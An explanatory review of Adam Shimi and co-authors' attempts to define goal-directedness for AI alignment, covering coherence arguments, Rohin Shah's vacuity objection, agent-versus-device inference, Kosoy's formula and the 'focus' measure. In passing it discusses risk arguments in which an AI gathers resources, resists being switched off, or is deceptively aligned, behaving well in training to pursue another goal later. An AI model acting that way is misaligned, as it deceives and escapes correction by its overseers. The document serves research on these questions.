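# Adam Shimi and co-authors on what it means for a system to pursue a goal

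## Why did anyone need a definition of goal-directedness?

Goal-directedness is the property of trying to achieve a goal. A chess program that works towards checkmate seems to have it and a falling stone does not. People disagree about harder cases, yet many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that the property is clear. In 2020 and 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang tried to make the concept precise in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Toying With Goal-Directedness* states the group's two aims, which were to formalise the intuitions behind the concept and to work out its relevance to AI safety.

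Shimi called this kind of work "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the foundations of AI alignment. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that deconfusion lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he puzzled over how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians had worked hard to develop. Shimi applied the same standard to goal-directedness. He would have welcomed a mathematical definition, but he would also have counted a breakdown into simpler parts, or an agreed list of examples, as progress.

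### The concepts involved

A *utility function* gives each state or history of the world a number, higher for what the agent prefers. A state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, while a history is a sequence of observations and actions. When an agent is unsure what a choice will lead to, the choice's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, which is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over every outcome o. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses fruit as an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and someone offers to take the agent's apple, toss a fair coin, and give one orange on heads or three plums on tails. The offer has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple has a utility of 1, so the agent should trade.

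A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its policy so that the system collects more reward. The designers write the reward function, but the trained policy doesn't necessarily contain a copy of it.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a low K because a one-line program prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. K defines exactly what it means for one description to be simpler than another, although no algorithm can compute K for every object.

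The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the *intentional stance*, a method of predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. The stance is useful when predicting the behavior from the laws of physics, or from what the system's parts are for, would take too long. For example, a spectator who cannot foresee any move by a strong Go program can still predict, from its "desire" to win, that it will beat an amateur. Dennett applies the stance even to thermostats, so it requires no particular machinery inside the system.

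### From a money pump to an AI with goals

Much of the earlier confidence that advanced AI would have goals rested on *coherence arguments*, which hold that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, or others can exploit its preferences. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a customer who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a mushroom slice and pays one cent to switch to pineapple. The seller then offers a free switch to onion, and another back to mushroom. The customer accepts both and ends up with the original slice and one cent less. This sequence of trades is a money pump, and accepting it is a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing every trade) does strictly better.

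A customer who sees all three offers coming can escape by stopping at the pineapple. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosophical defence of such arguments, describes a pump that works even on people with foresight. In pizza terms, the seller first offers to let the customer pay one cent to keep the mushrooms and receive no further offers. If the customer declines, the seller offers onions, and if the customer declines those, pineapple. Reasoning backwards, the customer sees that they would take pineapple over mushrooms at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between onions and pineapple, and they would choose onions. That makes the first offer a choice between mushrooms less one cent and onions. The customer prefers the mushrooms even at that price, so they pay to keep a slice they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

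Circular preferences break only one of the rules behind expected utility. Gustafsson lists four:

- completeness: the agent can rank any two prospects, or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: whoever ranks X above Y and Y above Z ranks X above Z;
- independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, leaves their ranking alone;
- continuity: roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could offset it.

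A theorem shows that preferences satisfying all four rules fit some expected-utility function, but not that a rational agent must satisfy the rules. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, which may be false. Gustafsson himself finds compelling money pumps for the first three rules, but only something close to one for continuity.

The route from here to a dangerous AI takes a few more steps:

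1. An agent whose choices fit no expected-utility function follows a dominated strategy somewhere.
2. A superintelligent AI would notice any such failure that people could notice. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually costs too much to compute, but he adds that human observers would be unable to see the lapses that remained.
3. To people, then, the AI will look like a maximiser of expected utility.
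4. A maximiser of expected utility pursues a goal, and almost any long-term goal gives it reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off.

Grace (2021) reconstructs this line of thought in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* and explains that "goal-directed" here means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Readers disagree about whether Yudkowsky intended the fourth step, but many took it from the literature.

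### The vacuity objection

Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the fourth step in December 2018. He argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a system maximises one does not rule out any behaviour.

The proof starts from any policy and builds a utility function, U, that checks each step against it. When an action a follows a history h, U(h, a) is 1 if a is what the policy would have chosen at that point and 0 if it is not. The policy gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less as soon as it departs from the original, so the original is optimal. This argument can fail if an agent can prolong its own existence, because it might depart once to collect more 1s later. Setting U to 0 at every step after the first departure prevents this.

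This construction works even for a robot that moves at random. Consisting of only a motor and a random number generator, the robot twitches left, left, right (LLR) over three steps. With two options at each step, there are eight possible histories. If LLR has utility 1 and the other seven have utility 0, the robot has achieved the highest utility available. Had it twitched right, left, right, a function that assigned 1 to RLR and 0 to the rest would have worked equally well. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that, over whole histories, an agent could always have a utility function that ranks what it actually did above everything else.

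Even if the robot breaks down at the second step, it counts as a maximiser of expected utility, because some utility function ranks that breakdown as ideal. That gives no one a reason to fear it. A machine designed to maximise the number of its future twitches also counts as one, but it seems to have a goal, which the robot does not. It would be more of a concern because it would have a reason to protect its power supply.

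The same trick makes the pizza customer's choices count as rational, because the customer can claim to have wanted exactly the history that involves trading slices in a circle and paying the cent. Gustafsson acknowledges the difficulty: if an agent may distinguish between outcomes as finely as it likes, no sequence of choices can show that it is irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only when a rational agent may care about the difference. This restriction on preferences comes from outside the mathematics. Defining utility functions only over states would also restrict preferences, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would take that form, and people care about more than the state of the world at a single moment.

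*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. This logic is valid, and the comment's author accepts it but still thinks that Shah missed a connection between coherence and goals. Other replies make the same complaint.

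### What Shah concluded

Shah held that intelligence alone does not imply goals. A system could predict the world superbly and choose its actions by some rule that made no use of the predictions. He agreed that nobody would want to build that particular system, but the coherence argument was supposed to work without assumptions about what people would build. In Shah (2019), *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he wrote that a superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency, because people have goals and want machines that advance them. But he denied that this outcome was mathematically inevitable, and he thought it was worth looking for alternatives. One candidate was an AI that follows instructions with enough common sense not to resist a change of instructions. Another was a collection of limited services, each working on a short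 task. He did not claim to know how to build either.

He also showed that several standard arguments for AI risk depend on goals, or on something close to them. The claim that an AI will seek resources and self-preservation assumes that the AI already has goals. So does the warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, one error might assign 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, which would be no disaster. The warning is convincing when the error concerns a broad concept such as human well-being, and a function built from such concepts already describes a goal. Worries about an AI seizing control of its own reward signal apply to systems that explicitly maximise reward.

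All of this depends on a distinction that Shah left to intuition. He counted improving human well-being as a goal, but not choosing actions that begin with the letter A, and he offered no rule for telling them apart. In the discussion under his 2019 post, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the field, said that he found it really confusing to think about corrigible agents (those that accept correction) in relation to goal-directed ones. Shah strongly agreed, and called this the biggest downside of trying to build AI without goals. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked about systems that try to satisfy a human's preferences while still learning what those preferences are. Shah answered that such a system was "kind of sort of goal-directed", since a goal drives its actions but the goal belongs to someone else. He was equally unsure about systems that imitate people. A search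 for alternatives would have to classify designs like these, and intuition was not enough to do so.

### Two sequences and a case for the project

Shah's objection takes up one of four posts on goals in his sequence *Value Learning*. The sequence covers whether an AI could learn the right utility function, then returns to the case for using utility functions at all. The four posts appeared between 1 December 2018 and 7 January 2019, according to *Goal-Directedness*, LessWrong's index of writing on the subject. Shimi was posting on the topic by February 2020, and Campolo by July.

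The group wrote two sequences of posts, and how much weight to give a claim depends partly on which sequence it comes from. "Toying With Goal-Directedness" contains posts from 2020 that Shimi and colleagues described as not fully polished, each closer to its author's ideas than to a consensus. "Deconfusing Goal-Directedness", which began in November 2020, was more deliberate. Its second post, a literature review, set out five tests for any proposed definition.

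The work opened with Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), which argues that nearly every approach to alignment would benefit from a clearer concept of goal-directedness. The reasons fall under three headings.

Some alignment plans rely on people or programs to oversee an AI during training, and these overseers need to know what to look for. In AI safety via debate, for instance, two AIs argue before a human judge, and some versions split a hard question among several AI helpers. A helper that tried to manipulate the final answer would probably need long-term plans, so a check for goal-directedness might expose it. Shimi also points to work on learned optimisers, which are systems that training has led to search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. Critics had complained that this work assumes the objective is stored explicitly inside the system. A clear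 account of goal-directedness would let researchers ask whether the work's warnings still apply to a system that pursues a goal without storing it explicitly.

*Additional structure on utility and reward functions.* This is a direct response to Shah. If every system maximises some utility function, then representing goals as utility functions allows far too many functions to count as goals. Shimi names three lines of research that represent goals this way. DeepMind's work on incentives examines which variables an agent would have reason to observe or control, given its utility function. Value learning is the attempt to infer what people care about. Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation requires an AI's actions to leave the achievable value at least as high as before, for a wide range of possible goals. Each would describe real systems better if it could exclude functions like the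 one that rewards only left, left, right.

One reason to define goal-directedness is that it seems to be a natural mathematical abstraction, which theorists who study agency and optimisation keep encountering. Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI seeks mathematical guarantees for learning systems, and Shimi expects such guarantees to depend on how goal-directed a system is. He also sees a use for the concept in *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

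Shimi granted that some of his reasons were less straightforward than others. The second is the best supported, because Shah had already shown the problem that a definition would fix. The argument about overseeing depends on an unproved link between manipulation and long-term goals. As part of the third, Shimi had written that an agent inside the world cannot hold an exact model of it, since the model would have to contain itself without end. Vladimir Nesov promptly replied in the comments that a program can contain a complete description of itself, and Shimi conceded that he had mixed up two separate problems. The correction doesn't affect his claim about abstraction, which requires only that a goal can describe a system much more briefly than a list of its parts.

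## What must a definition of goal-directedness get right?

In January 2021, Shimi, Campolo and Collman published a review of what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goals. They wanted tests that could rule out a bad definition. Following a suggestion of Kosoy's, they treated intuitions as philosophy's counterpart to experimental data, which a definition should match in simple cases. They drew five tests from the literature:

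- Restricted goals: not every utility function can count as a goal.
- Explainability: a definition should provide a way to explain a system's behaviour by its goals. The more goal-directed the system, the better this explanation should predict, compared with a mechanical one.
- Generalization: the more goal-directed a system is, the more it adapts its behaviour when its environment changes.
- Far-sightedness: more goal-directed systems have goals with longer timescales.
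- Competence: a system needs only a minimum of *ideal accomplishment*, which is how far it is able to achieve its goal across contexts. Its *efficiency*, which is how quickly or directly it moves towards the goal, should rise with goal-directedness.

Shimi and co-authors did not endorse all five tests. When Shah summarised the review for his newsletter, he described them as properties that a goal-directed system should have. Shimi replied that the authors had only taken the tests from other people's work to force a discussion of each, and Shah changed the wording.

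### Where the tests came from

The restriction on goals answers Shah's vacuity objection. Shimi and co-authors found critics who disputed Shah's conclusions, but none who defended counting every utility function as a goal. Some researchers proposed keeping only simple utility functions. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo preferred to drop utility functions and describe an agent's goals using the agent's own concepts, including concepts of moral rules or of its own thoughts. That would require a way to find concepts inside a trained system, a problem Shimi and co-authors considered far from solved.

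For generalization, Shimi and co-authors drew on more than fifty years of research on habits, surveyed by the neuroscientists Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan. Habits are automatic and take little effort but are inflexible, while goal-directed behaviour takes deliberation and can change with circumstances. A commuter who drives to a closed bridge out of habit has to think about the destination to find another route. Shah had similarly said that a goal-directed agent has some goal from which one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances, by working out what would best achieve that goal. Shimi and co-authors found no one who disagreed, at least for reasonably competent systems. DeepMind's *Discovering Agents* later based a causal definition on a related idea, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

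Far-sightedness has narrower support. Psychologists and Dennett ascribe goals even to a system that considers only the next few seconds, but alignment researchers want a goal-directed system to look further ahead, probably because the dangers they study take time to develop. An AI that gathers resources, or that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, must aim at more than immediate results. Ngo made scale one of his criteria for goal-directedness, and Shah's examples of AI without goals included designs that attend only to a supervisor's short-term preferences.

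The competence test separates two kinds of success, ideal accomplishment and efficiency. In chess, ideal accomplishment is the ability to win against a range of opponents, and efficiency concerns such things as how many moves a win takes. Dennett would say that a weak player wants to win as much as a strong one does but has worse beliefs about the game. Some experimental support comes from Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who inferred the goals of planners with limited rationality, though only from a small set of candidate goals. Efficiency differs from ideal accomplishment because the intentional stance assumes that a system acts rationally on its beliefs.

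Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* complicate the link between goal-directedness and efficiency. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one. The hope is that it will still run a successful paperclip factory without trying to turn the universe into paperclips. If it can pursue the goal while giving up efficiency, efficiency may have more to do with the dangers of goal-directedness than with goal-directedness itself.

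### Testing explanations on a grid

Most work on inferring goals asks which goal a system is pursuing, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asked whether it makes sense to ascribe a goal at all. They compared two descriptions of a system. A *device* maps its observations and past actions directly to its next action. An *agent* takes the actions that best serve a utility function, apart from some random errors. Starting from even odds, the method calculates how probable each description makes the observed behaviour and then applies Bayes' rule:

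P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent model has four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device model uses only the kind of cell ahead and the triangle's last move, which makes 24 possible situations. When a situation first arises, the device model gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes up, "up" gets a probability of 2/5 the next time that situation arises, then 3/6 if the triangle goes up again, and so on, so repeated reactions become easy to predict.

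Orseau and colleagues reported the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device model scored 18.01 and the agent model 37.48, which makes the behaviour nearly 300 million times more probable under the device model. The triangle kept reacting the same way to the same few situations, and no balloon could explain its moves as a goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device model scored 18.16 and the agent model 11.31. The agent model made this route about 940 times more probable because one of the four possible goals explained all of it.

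The other cases were less obvious:

- The triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The agent model still won, by 72.04 to 83.53, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.
- The triangle followed the walls, which might look like a desire to avoid them. But the rule "when there is a wall ahead, turn" explained this better, by 20.09 to 45.55.
- The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent model with a fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device model's 64.49, but one that allowed occasional changes of goal scored 30.30.
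- The triangle moved at random for 100 steps. Both models did badly, with 141.64 for the device and 144.11 for the agent.

These results match intuition, but the experimenters chose the four goals by hand. If they had included running in circles as a goal, the agent model could have explained that too. Shimi made this criticism in a later review, and also worried that a trivial goal, such as a constant reward, would explain every behaviour. This second worry seems misplaced, because a constant reward makes all four moves equally good, so the agent model gives each a probability of 1/4 and predicts no better than random guessing. Shimi's criticism of how the agent model handles mistakes is stronger. The model treats them as random, whereas an average chess player loses to a grandmaster because of false beliefs about the position.

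A deeper difficulty arises if the device model may use any program, because some programs can simulate an agent. Describing an agent as a device then never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalising programs that take a long time to run, which counts against such simulations. The choice of penalty then affects whether a system is judged to be an agent. They accepted this and called their probability subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes more generally that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. If so, any definition that passes the explainability test will describe the observer's models as well as the system.

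### Why not just say "optimization" or "agency"?

Shimi and his co-authors considered two meanings of optimization. In the first, a system searches through possibilities for the best option. On Dennett's view, a thermostat has a goal but runs no search, so goal-directedness does not require this kind of optimization. In the second, from the alignment researcher Alex Flint, an optimizing system reliably pushes the world towards a small set of target states. A growing tree does that but hardly passes all five tests, and an incompetent system could have a goal without reliably reaching it.

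Agency overlaps more with goal-directedness, and Ngo uses the two words interchangeably. But Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who define agency for biology and other fields, also require that a system set itself apart from its surroundings and act by its own norms. A program that optimises a function chosen by its designers would not qualify. The standard AI textbook, by contrast, counts many programs as agents and calls only some of them goal-based. Shimi and co-authors decided that goal-directedness was easier to work with than agency.

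### Four proposals

Dennett's intentional stance does well on explainability, which is its whole purpose, and on generalization, because a system with accurate beliefs will adjust to new surroundings. But it lacks an exact account of what a goal is or of when one explanation is better than another. People also apply the stance readily. For example, in the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning statements into questions.

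Ronny's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers a more exact version, in which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximiser of expected utility. The "best" way could be the one that is quickest or needs the least computation, which is also the appeal of Dennett's stance, or it could be the shortest program. A program that predicts a twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the whole world and a utility function that favours those exact twitches. Requiring the shortest program therefore rules out utility functions that merely copy the behaviour, although Ronny left open how to measure simplicity.

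Shah objected in the comments that Ronny's definition is too broad. He said that many of his relatives predict their laptops best by imagining that they want something, but have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Another commenter pointed out that the definition is hard to use in advance, because anyone who can calculate a system's behaviour well enough to compare it with a maximiser's could check directly whether it will deceive people.

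Ngo looked inside the system instead and listed six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are distant in space and time;
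- coherence: its parts work together on the plan it judges best;
- flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

Shimi and his co-authors thought Ngo's list explained how goal-directedness arises better than it explained what to expect from a goal-directed system. Ngo replied that the origins mattered more, since nobody yet had an artificial general intelligence to observe. Shimi and his co-authors found no other source that required self-awareness.

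### Kosoy's formula

Only Kosoy's proposal was completely formal. It says that a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that, for every policy π′:

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

The prior ζ (zeta) represents beliefs about the environment before any observations. E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of following π, given those beliefs. The condition before "then" holds for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π.

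In the rest of the formula, K(π′) and K(U) are the Kolmogorov complexities of the policy and the utility function, meaning the lengths in bits of the shortest programs that compute them. ζ₀ is the *Solomonoff prior*, which assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis about the world and more to those with short programs. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀, so peculiar beliefs lower the score. Suppose U takes 100 bits, the divergence is 20 bits, and the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 500. Relative to that goal, π scores 500 − 100 − 20 = 380. A high score means that matching the policy's performance takes far more information than stating its goal.

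This keeps the definition from being vacuous. Since π does as well as itself, K(π) must also be at least as large as the right-hand side. Shah's purpose-built utility function contains a copy of π, so K(U) is about as large as K(π), and g can't be much above zero. A constant utility function doesn't allow a large g either, because some very short policy does as well on it as π.

K counts only programs that actually carry out a policy, so the short description "the best policy for U and ζ" doesn't keep every score low. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, and a goal with such a prior may have no program that acts perfectly. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so doing better than all of them takes a longer program. Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if no program can match it. No real machine could have such a policy, since its own program would match it, but Kosoy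 also proposed a version that accounts for computing time and memory.

Kosoy gave a short proof that, when two policies are scored against the same goal, the one with the higher score has higher expected utility. Let policies π₁ and π₂ have scores g₁ > g₂ for the same U and ζ, and let C = D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U).

1. π₂ does not reach a score of g₁. So some policy π does at least as well as π₂ and has a program shorter than g₁ + C.
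2. π₁ does reach g₁. So every policy that does at least as well as π₁ needs at least g₁ + C bits.
3. π is too short to meet that requirement, so it does worse than π₁.
4. π₂ does no better than π, and π does worse than π₁. Therefore π₂ does worse than π₁.

So efficiency rises with the score, as the competence test requires. Explainability is less certain, because the formula sets a minimum length for a policy but no maximum. A policy with a high finite score might still be hard to explain in terms of its goal.

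The table gives the scores for all four proposals. Shimi and his co-authors discussed Ronny's version only where it changed the account of goals, and its other entries are the same as those for the intentional stance.

| Test | Intentional stance | Ronny's version | Ngo's traits | Kosoy's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Does not define a goal | Utility functions that explain more simply than a mechanism | The system's own concepts; hard to evaluate | A utility function and a prior |
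| Explainability | Strong | Strong | Good | Clear only for a perfect score |
| Generalization | Good | Good | Good, given competence | Good |
| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | Not addressed | Required | Not addressed |
| Competence | Good | Good | Efficiency should follow | Good, with a proof |

Shimi and his co-authors judged Ronny's version and Kosoy's formula the most promising, but did not say that either captures far-sightedness. Shah's newsletter, however, said that an approach like Ronny's did well on all five tests. Yet a system that cares only about the next second could count as highly goal-directed under either definition. This is a serious gap for anyone using the concept in arguments about AI seizing resources or resisting shutdown.

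### Should the definition start from the risk arguments?

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, questioned the whole method in a comment on the review. He wanted to look for a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If none existed, he argued, that would be good news, because the arguments would be wrong. Shimi doubted anyone could prove that no definition would work. He preferred to formalise the cluster of ideas people already had in mind and then see whether the arguments held.

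Shimi defended this choice in a separate post later that month. He called Kokotajlo's method the backward approach and his own the forward approach. He had tried working backward from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that most goals would lead an AI to improve itself. The argument assumes that a goal-directed system will do things that clearly help it reach its goal. But this was the property Shimi was trying to define, so the backward approach seemed to lead back to the intuitions.

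Ngo replied that the two approaches were hardly distinct. He argued that intuitions about human goals alone would miss important cases, and that intuitions about superintelligent machines already involve the risks. He also thought looking for one fundamental property was a mistake, since philosophers have no formal definition of a table or a democracy either. He recommended asking which traits make an AI dangerous, what kind of thinking produces them, and what training produces that thinking. Shimi largely agreed, though he still hoped to find a core concept first and then adapt it to AI.

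Shah also said that he would choose whichever definition made the risk argument work best. In a comment on *grokking the intentional stance*, he explained why predictability was not enough. The risk argument has to explain why an AI would do something new and catastrophic once people deploy it, and the usual answer is that the AI has the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the AI's behaviour, the argument still has to explain why the stance would work. Definitions based only on prediction can't easily avoid this objection, because they summarise the behaviour that the argument is supposed to explain.

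In August 2021, Shimi withdrew his position in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, writing "I was wrong". He had argued elsewhere that deconfusion should always start from applications, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had pressed him on the point. Shimi now thought that ignoring applications had slowed him down, because he had followed tangents with no way to check whether they mattered and had missed research directions that even a quick look at the applications would have suggested. He named four applications, each of which limits what a definition can be.

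Shimi proposed that a definition should make high goal-directedness necessary, but not necessarily sufficient, for subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. This weakens Shah's objection about laptops, because a laptop could then count as goal-directed without being dangerous.

Shimi wanted a stricter condition for learned optimisers. If a system is goal-directed, the known warnings about learned optimisers should apply to it, even if it runs no explicit search. A definition that counts harmless laptops as goal-directed would fail this condition.

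Approval-directed systems do what they expect a human overseer to approve of. Shah and Paul Christiano, who proposed the design, regarded such systems as less goal-directed than pure maximisers. Shimi shared this intuition and made it a constraint on the definition, but admitted he could not yet explain it convincingly.

The remaining application of a definition is to replace optimal policies, which researchers often use as a stand-in for an AI with goals. The Go program AlphaGo plays extremely well, but not optimally, and Shimi expected the same of nearly any AI built for a real task. A danger that competent systems share will arrive much sooner than one that requires optimality, which may never matter. He therefore wanted a definition that covers an average chess player, because he thought goal-directedness is more about really trying to achieve a goal than about achieving it. Kosoy's formula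 does not separate trying from achieving. For a shared goal, a higher score always means higher expected utility, so an average player can never score above a grandmaster, however hard each tries.

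## Can pursuit of a goal be measured apart from success?

AlphaGo usually beats people at Go but consistently loses to AlphaZero, a stronger program from the same company. In *Focus* (2020), Shimi considered AlphaGo still goal-directed towards winning even when it plays AlphaZero. He accepted Dennett's intentional stance, but not the view that taking the stance means predicting success. He allowed that some minimum competence might still be necessary, since a player can be so bad that observers doubt whether it is trying to win.

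He proposed a measure of how much a system tries to accomplish a given goal, and called it focus. The 2020 version has four steps:

1. Describe the goal as a set of states, G. In Go, G could contain every final position in which the player has won.
2. Write a reward function that gives 1 in the states in G and 0 everywhere else.
3. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce from this reward, including those from training that stopped early.
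4. Measure how far the system's policy is from the nearest policy in the collection. Focus is inversely proportional to this distance.

For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, Shimi suggested the Hamming distance, which counts the states where two policies choose differently. If a policy disagrees with the nearest trained policy in 5 states out of 100, the distance is 5, or 0.05 as a share of all states. Because the collection includes policies from early in training, the measure separates trying from succeeding. A half-trained Go player loses most of its games, but its policy is in the collection, so its distance is zero and its focus is as high as possible.

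Replying to the post, Tan Zhi-Xuan described a model that separates competence from effort, in which an agent searches for a plan with limited computation. One agent may search skilfully but briefly, while another searches badly but long enough to still find the right answer. Both get the top focus score if training could have produced their policies, so focus reflects what a system aims at more than how hard it tries.

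### Which policies count as trained?

If training can start from any policy and stop immediately, the collection contains every policy, and every system is maximally focused on every goal. Shimi therefore wanted to require a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the value of every state at least once. Collman replied that this was either too strict or too lenient. A program that stores a separate value for each state would have to visit every position in Go, which would make it an extremely strong player. A program that estimates values with a single function, such as a neural network, can change its estimates for all positions in one update, so it would meet the condition after hardly any training.

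Shah found another problem with the minimum. Suppose someone who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A policy that had already learned about every state would have avoided the fruit, so trying it counts against the person's focus on sweet things. Shimi agreed that this limited the measure but noted that the person could still score well if such mistakes were rare.

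Shah mainly objected that the policies in the collection adapt badly to new situations, since he considered adaptation a key feature of goal-directedness. Shimi had suggested using one algorithm, SARSA, to keep the collection manageable. Basic SARSA keeps a table of values and updates only the entry for the state it has just met, so what it learns in one state makes no difference in any other. Allowing every possible algorithm would not help, because any policy could then enter the collection through an algorithm such as "if the goal is G, output this particular policy; otherwise train normally". Shimi conceded that reinforcement learning might be the wrong tool, but he still believed there was some way to measure focus without competence. A later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, also compares a policy with a set that includes unsuccessful ones, but it defines the set without any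 training.

### Neighbouring goals and larger goals

Campolo tested the distance on a chain of states. An agent starts in state 1 and can always move one state forward or return to the start. One agent gets a reward only in state 50 and another only in state 51. Each agent's best policy is to move forward until it reaches its rewarded state and then return. These policies differ only in state 50, where the first agent returns and the second moves on. In a chain of 100 states, the distance between them is only 1/100, so by this measure each agent is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. The distance approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

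Campolo wondered whether this was a problem, since it might mean that the goals are similar. Shimi thought that behaviour perhaps could not distinguish between the goals. But the agents' results are very different. The second agent passes through state 50 once every 51 steps, nearly as often as the first agent, which does so once every 50. The first agent always turns back at state 50, so it never reaches state 51, yet its focus on state 51 is nearly perfect. The Hamming distance gives every state the same weight, including state 50, where the agent's choice determines whether it reaches state 51.

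Large goals cause the opposite problem. If G contains every state, every policy earns the maximum reward, so every system is perfectly focused on the goal "any state". Collman gave a less extreme example, a system that fetches bananas. He did not want to call it maximally focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess".

Collman suggested defining a goal across many environments, as a function that gives a set of target states for each one. The score would be 1 divided by the system's greatest distance, in any environment, from a policy trained on that goal. Suppose that in a room full of bananas, the banana-fetcher is 0.02 away from a policy trained on "bananas or chess". In a room with no bananas and a chessboard on which one move wins, it ignores the board and is 0.5 away. Its score is 1/0.5 = 2, whereas the first room alone would have given 1/0.02 = 50.

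Shimi liked the proposal but doubted it solved the problem, because he thought adding states to a goal could never lower a system's focus on it. That claim depends on comparing the system with a very broad set of policies. If a chess win is one move away and the bananas are far off, thorough training on "bananas or chess" will produce policies that take the win, and a system that fetches bananas will be some distance from them. Shimi preferred to give less weight to goals with more states, so that a modest focus on a demanding goal would count for more than a perfect focus on a trivial one.

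### Behaviour or mechanism?

Shimi based focus on behaviour alone. In another post from June 2020, he argued that two systems that act identically in every possible environment must be equally goal-directed, even if one is only a giant table of responses. He wanted to use goal-directedness to predict how safe and how competitive a system would be, and both depend on what the system does. In practice, nobody can observe a system in every environment, so researchers would have to look inside it to compute how goal-directed it is, but Shimi kept internal structure out of the definition.

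Ngo objected that observing a deceptively aligned AI would not reveal its goal, because such an AI behaves well during training to serve a different goal that it will pursue later. Shimi replied that his definition covers everything the system would do, including after training, and that inspecting its internals might expose the deception. This answers the objection to the definition, but detecting the deception in practice would depend entirely on the inspection. Ngo also pointed out that AlphaGo searches through possible games, while one of its neural networks can play very well without search. An observer could hardly distinguish the two by their moves, but knowing which is playing helps to predict moves in unfamiliar positions.

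In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi restated his view more cautiously. He wanted to know which behaviours to expect from a goal-directed system. He argued that a structural definition would also have to answer this question, since any restriction on a system's structure restricts what it does. He admitted that his approach would fail if nobody could specify this range of behaviours precisely.

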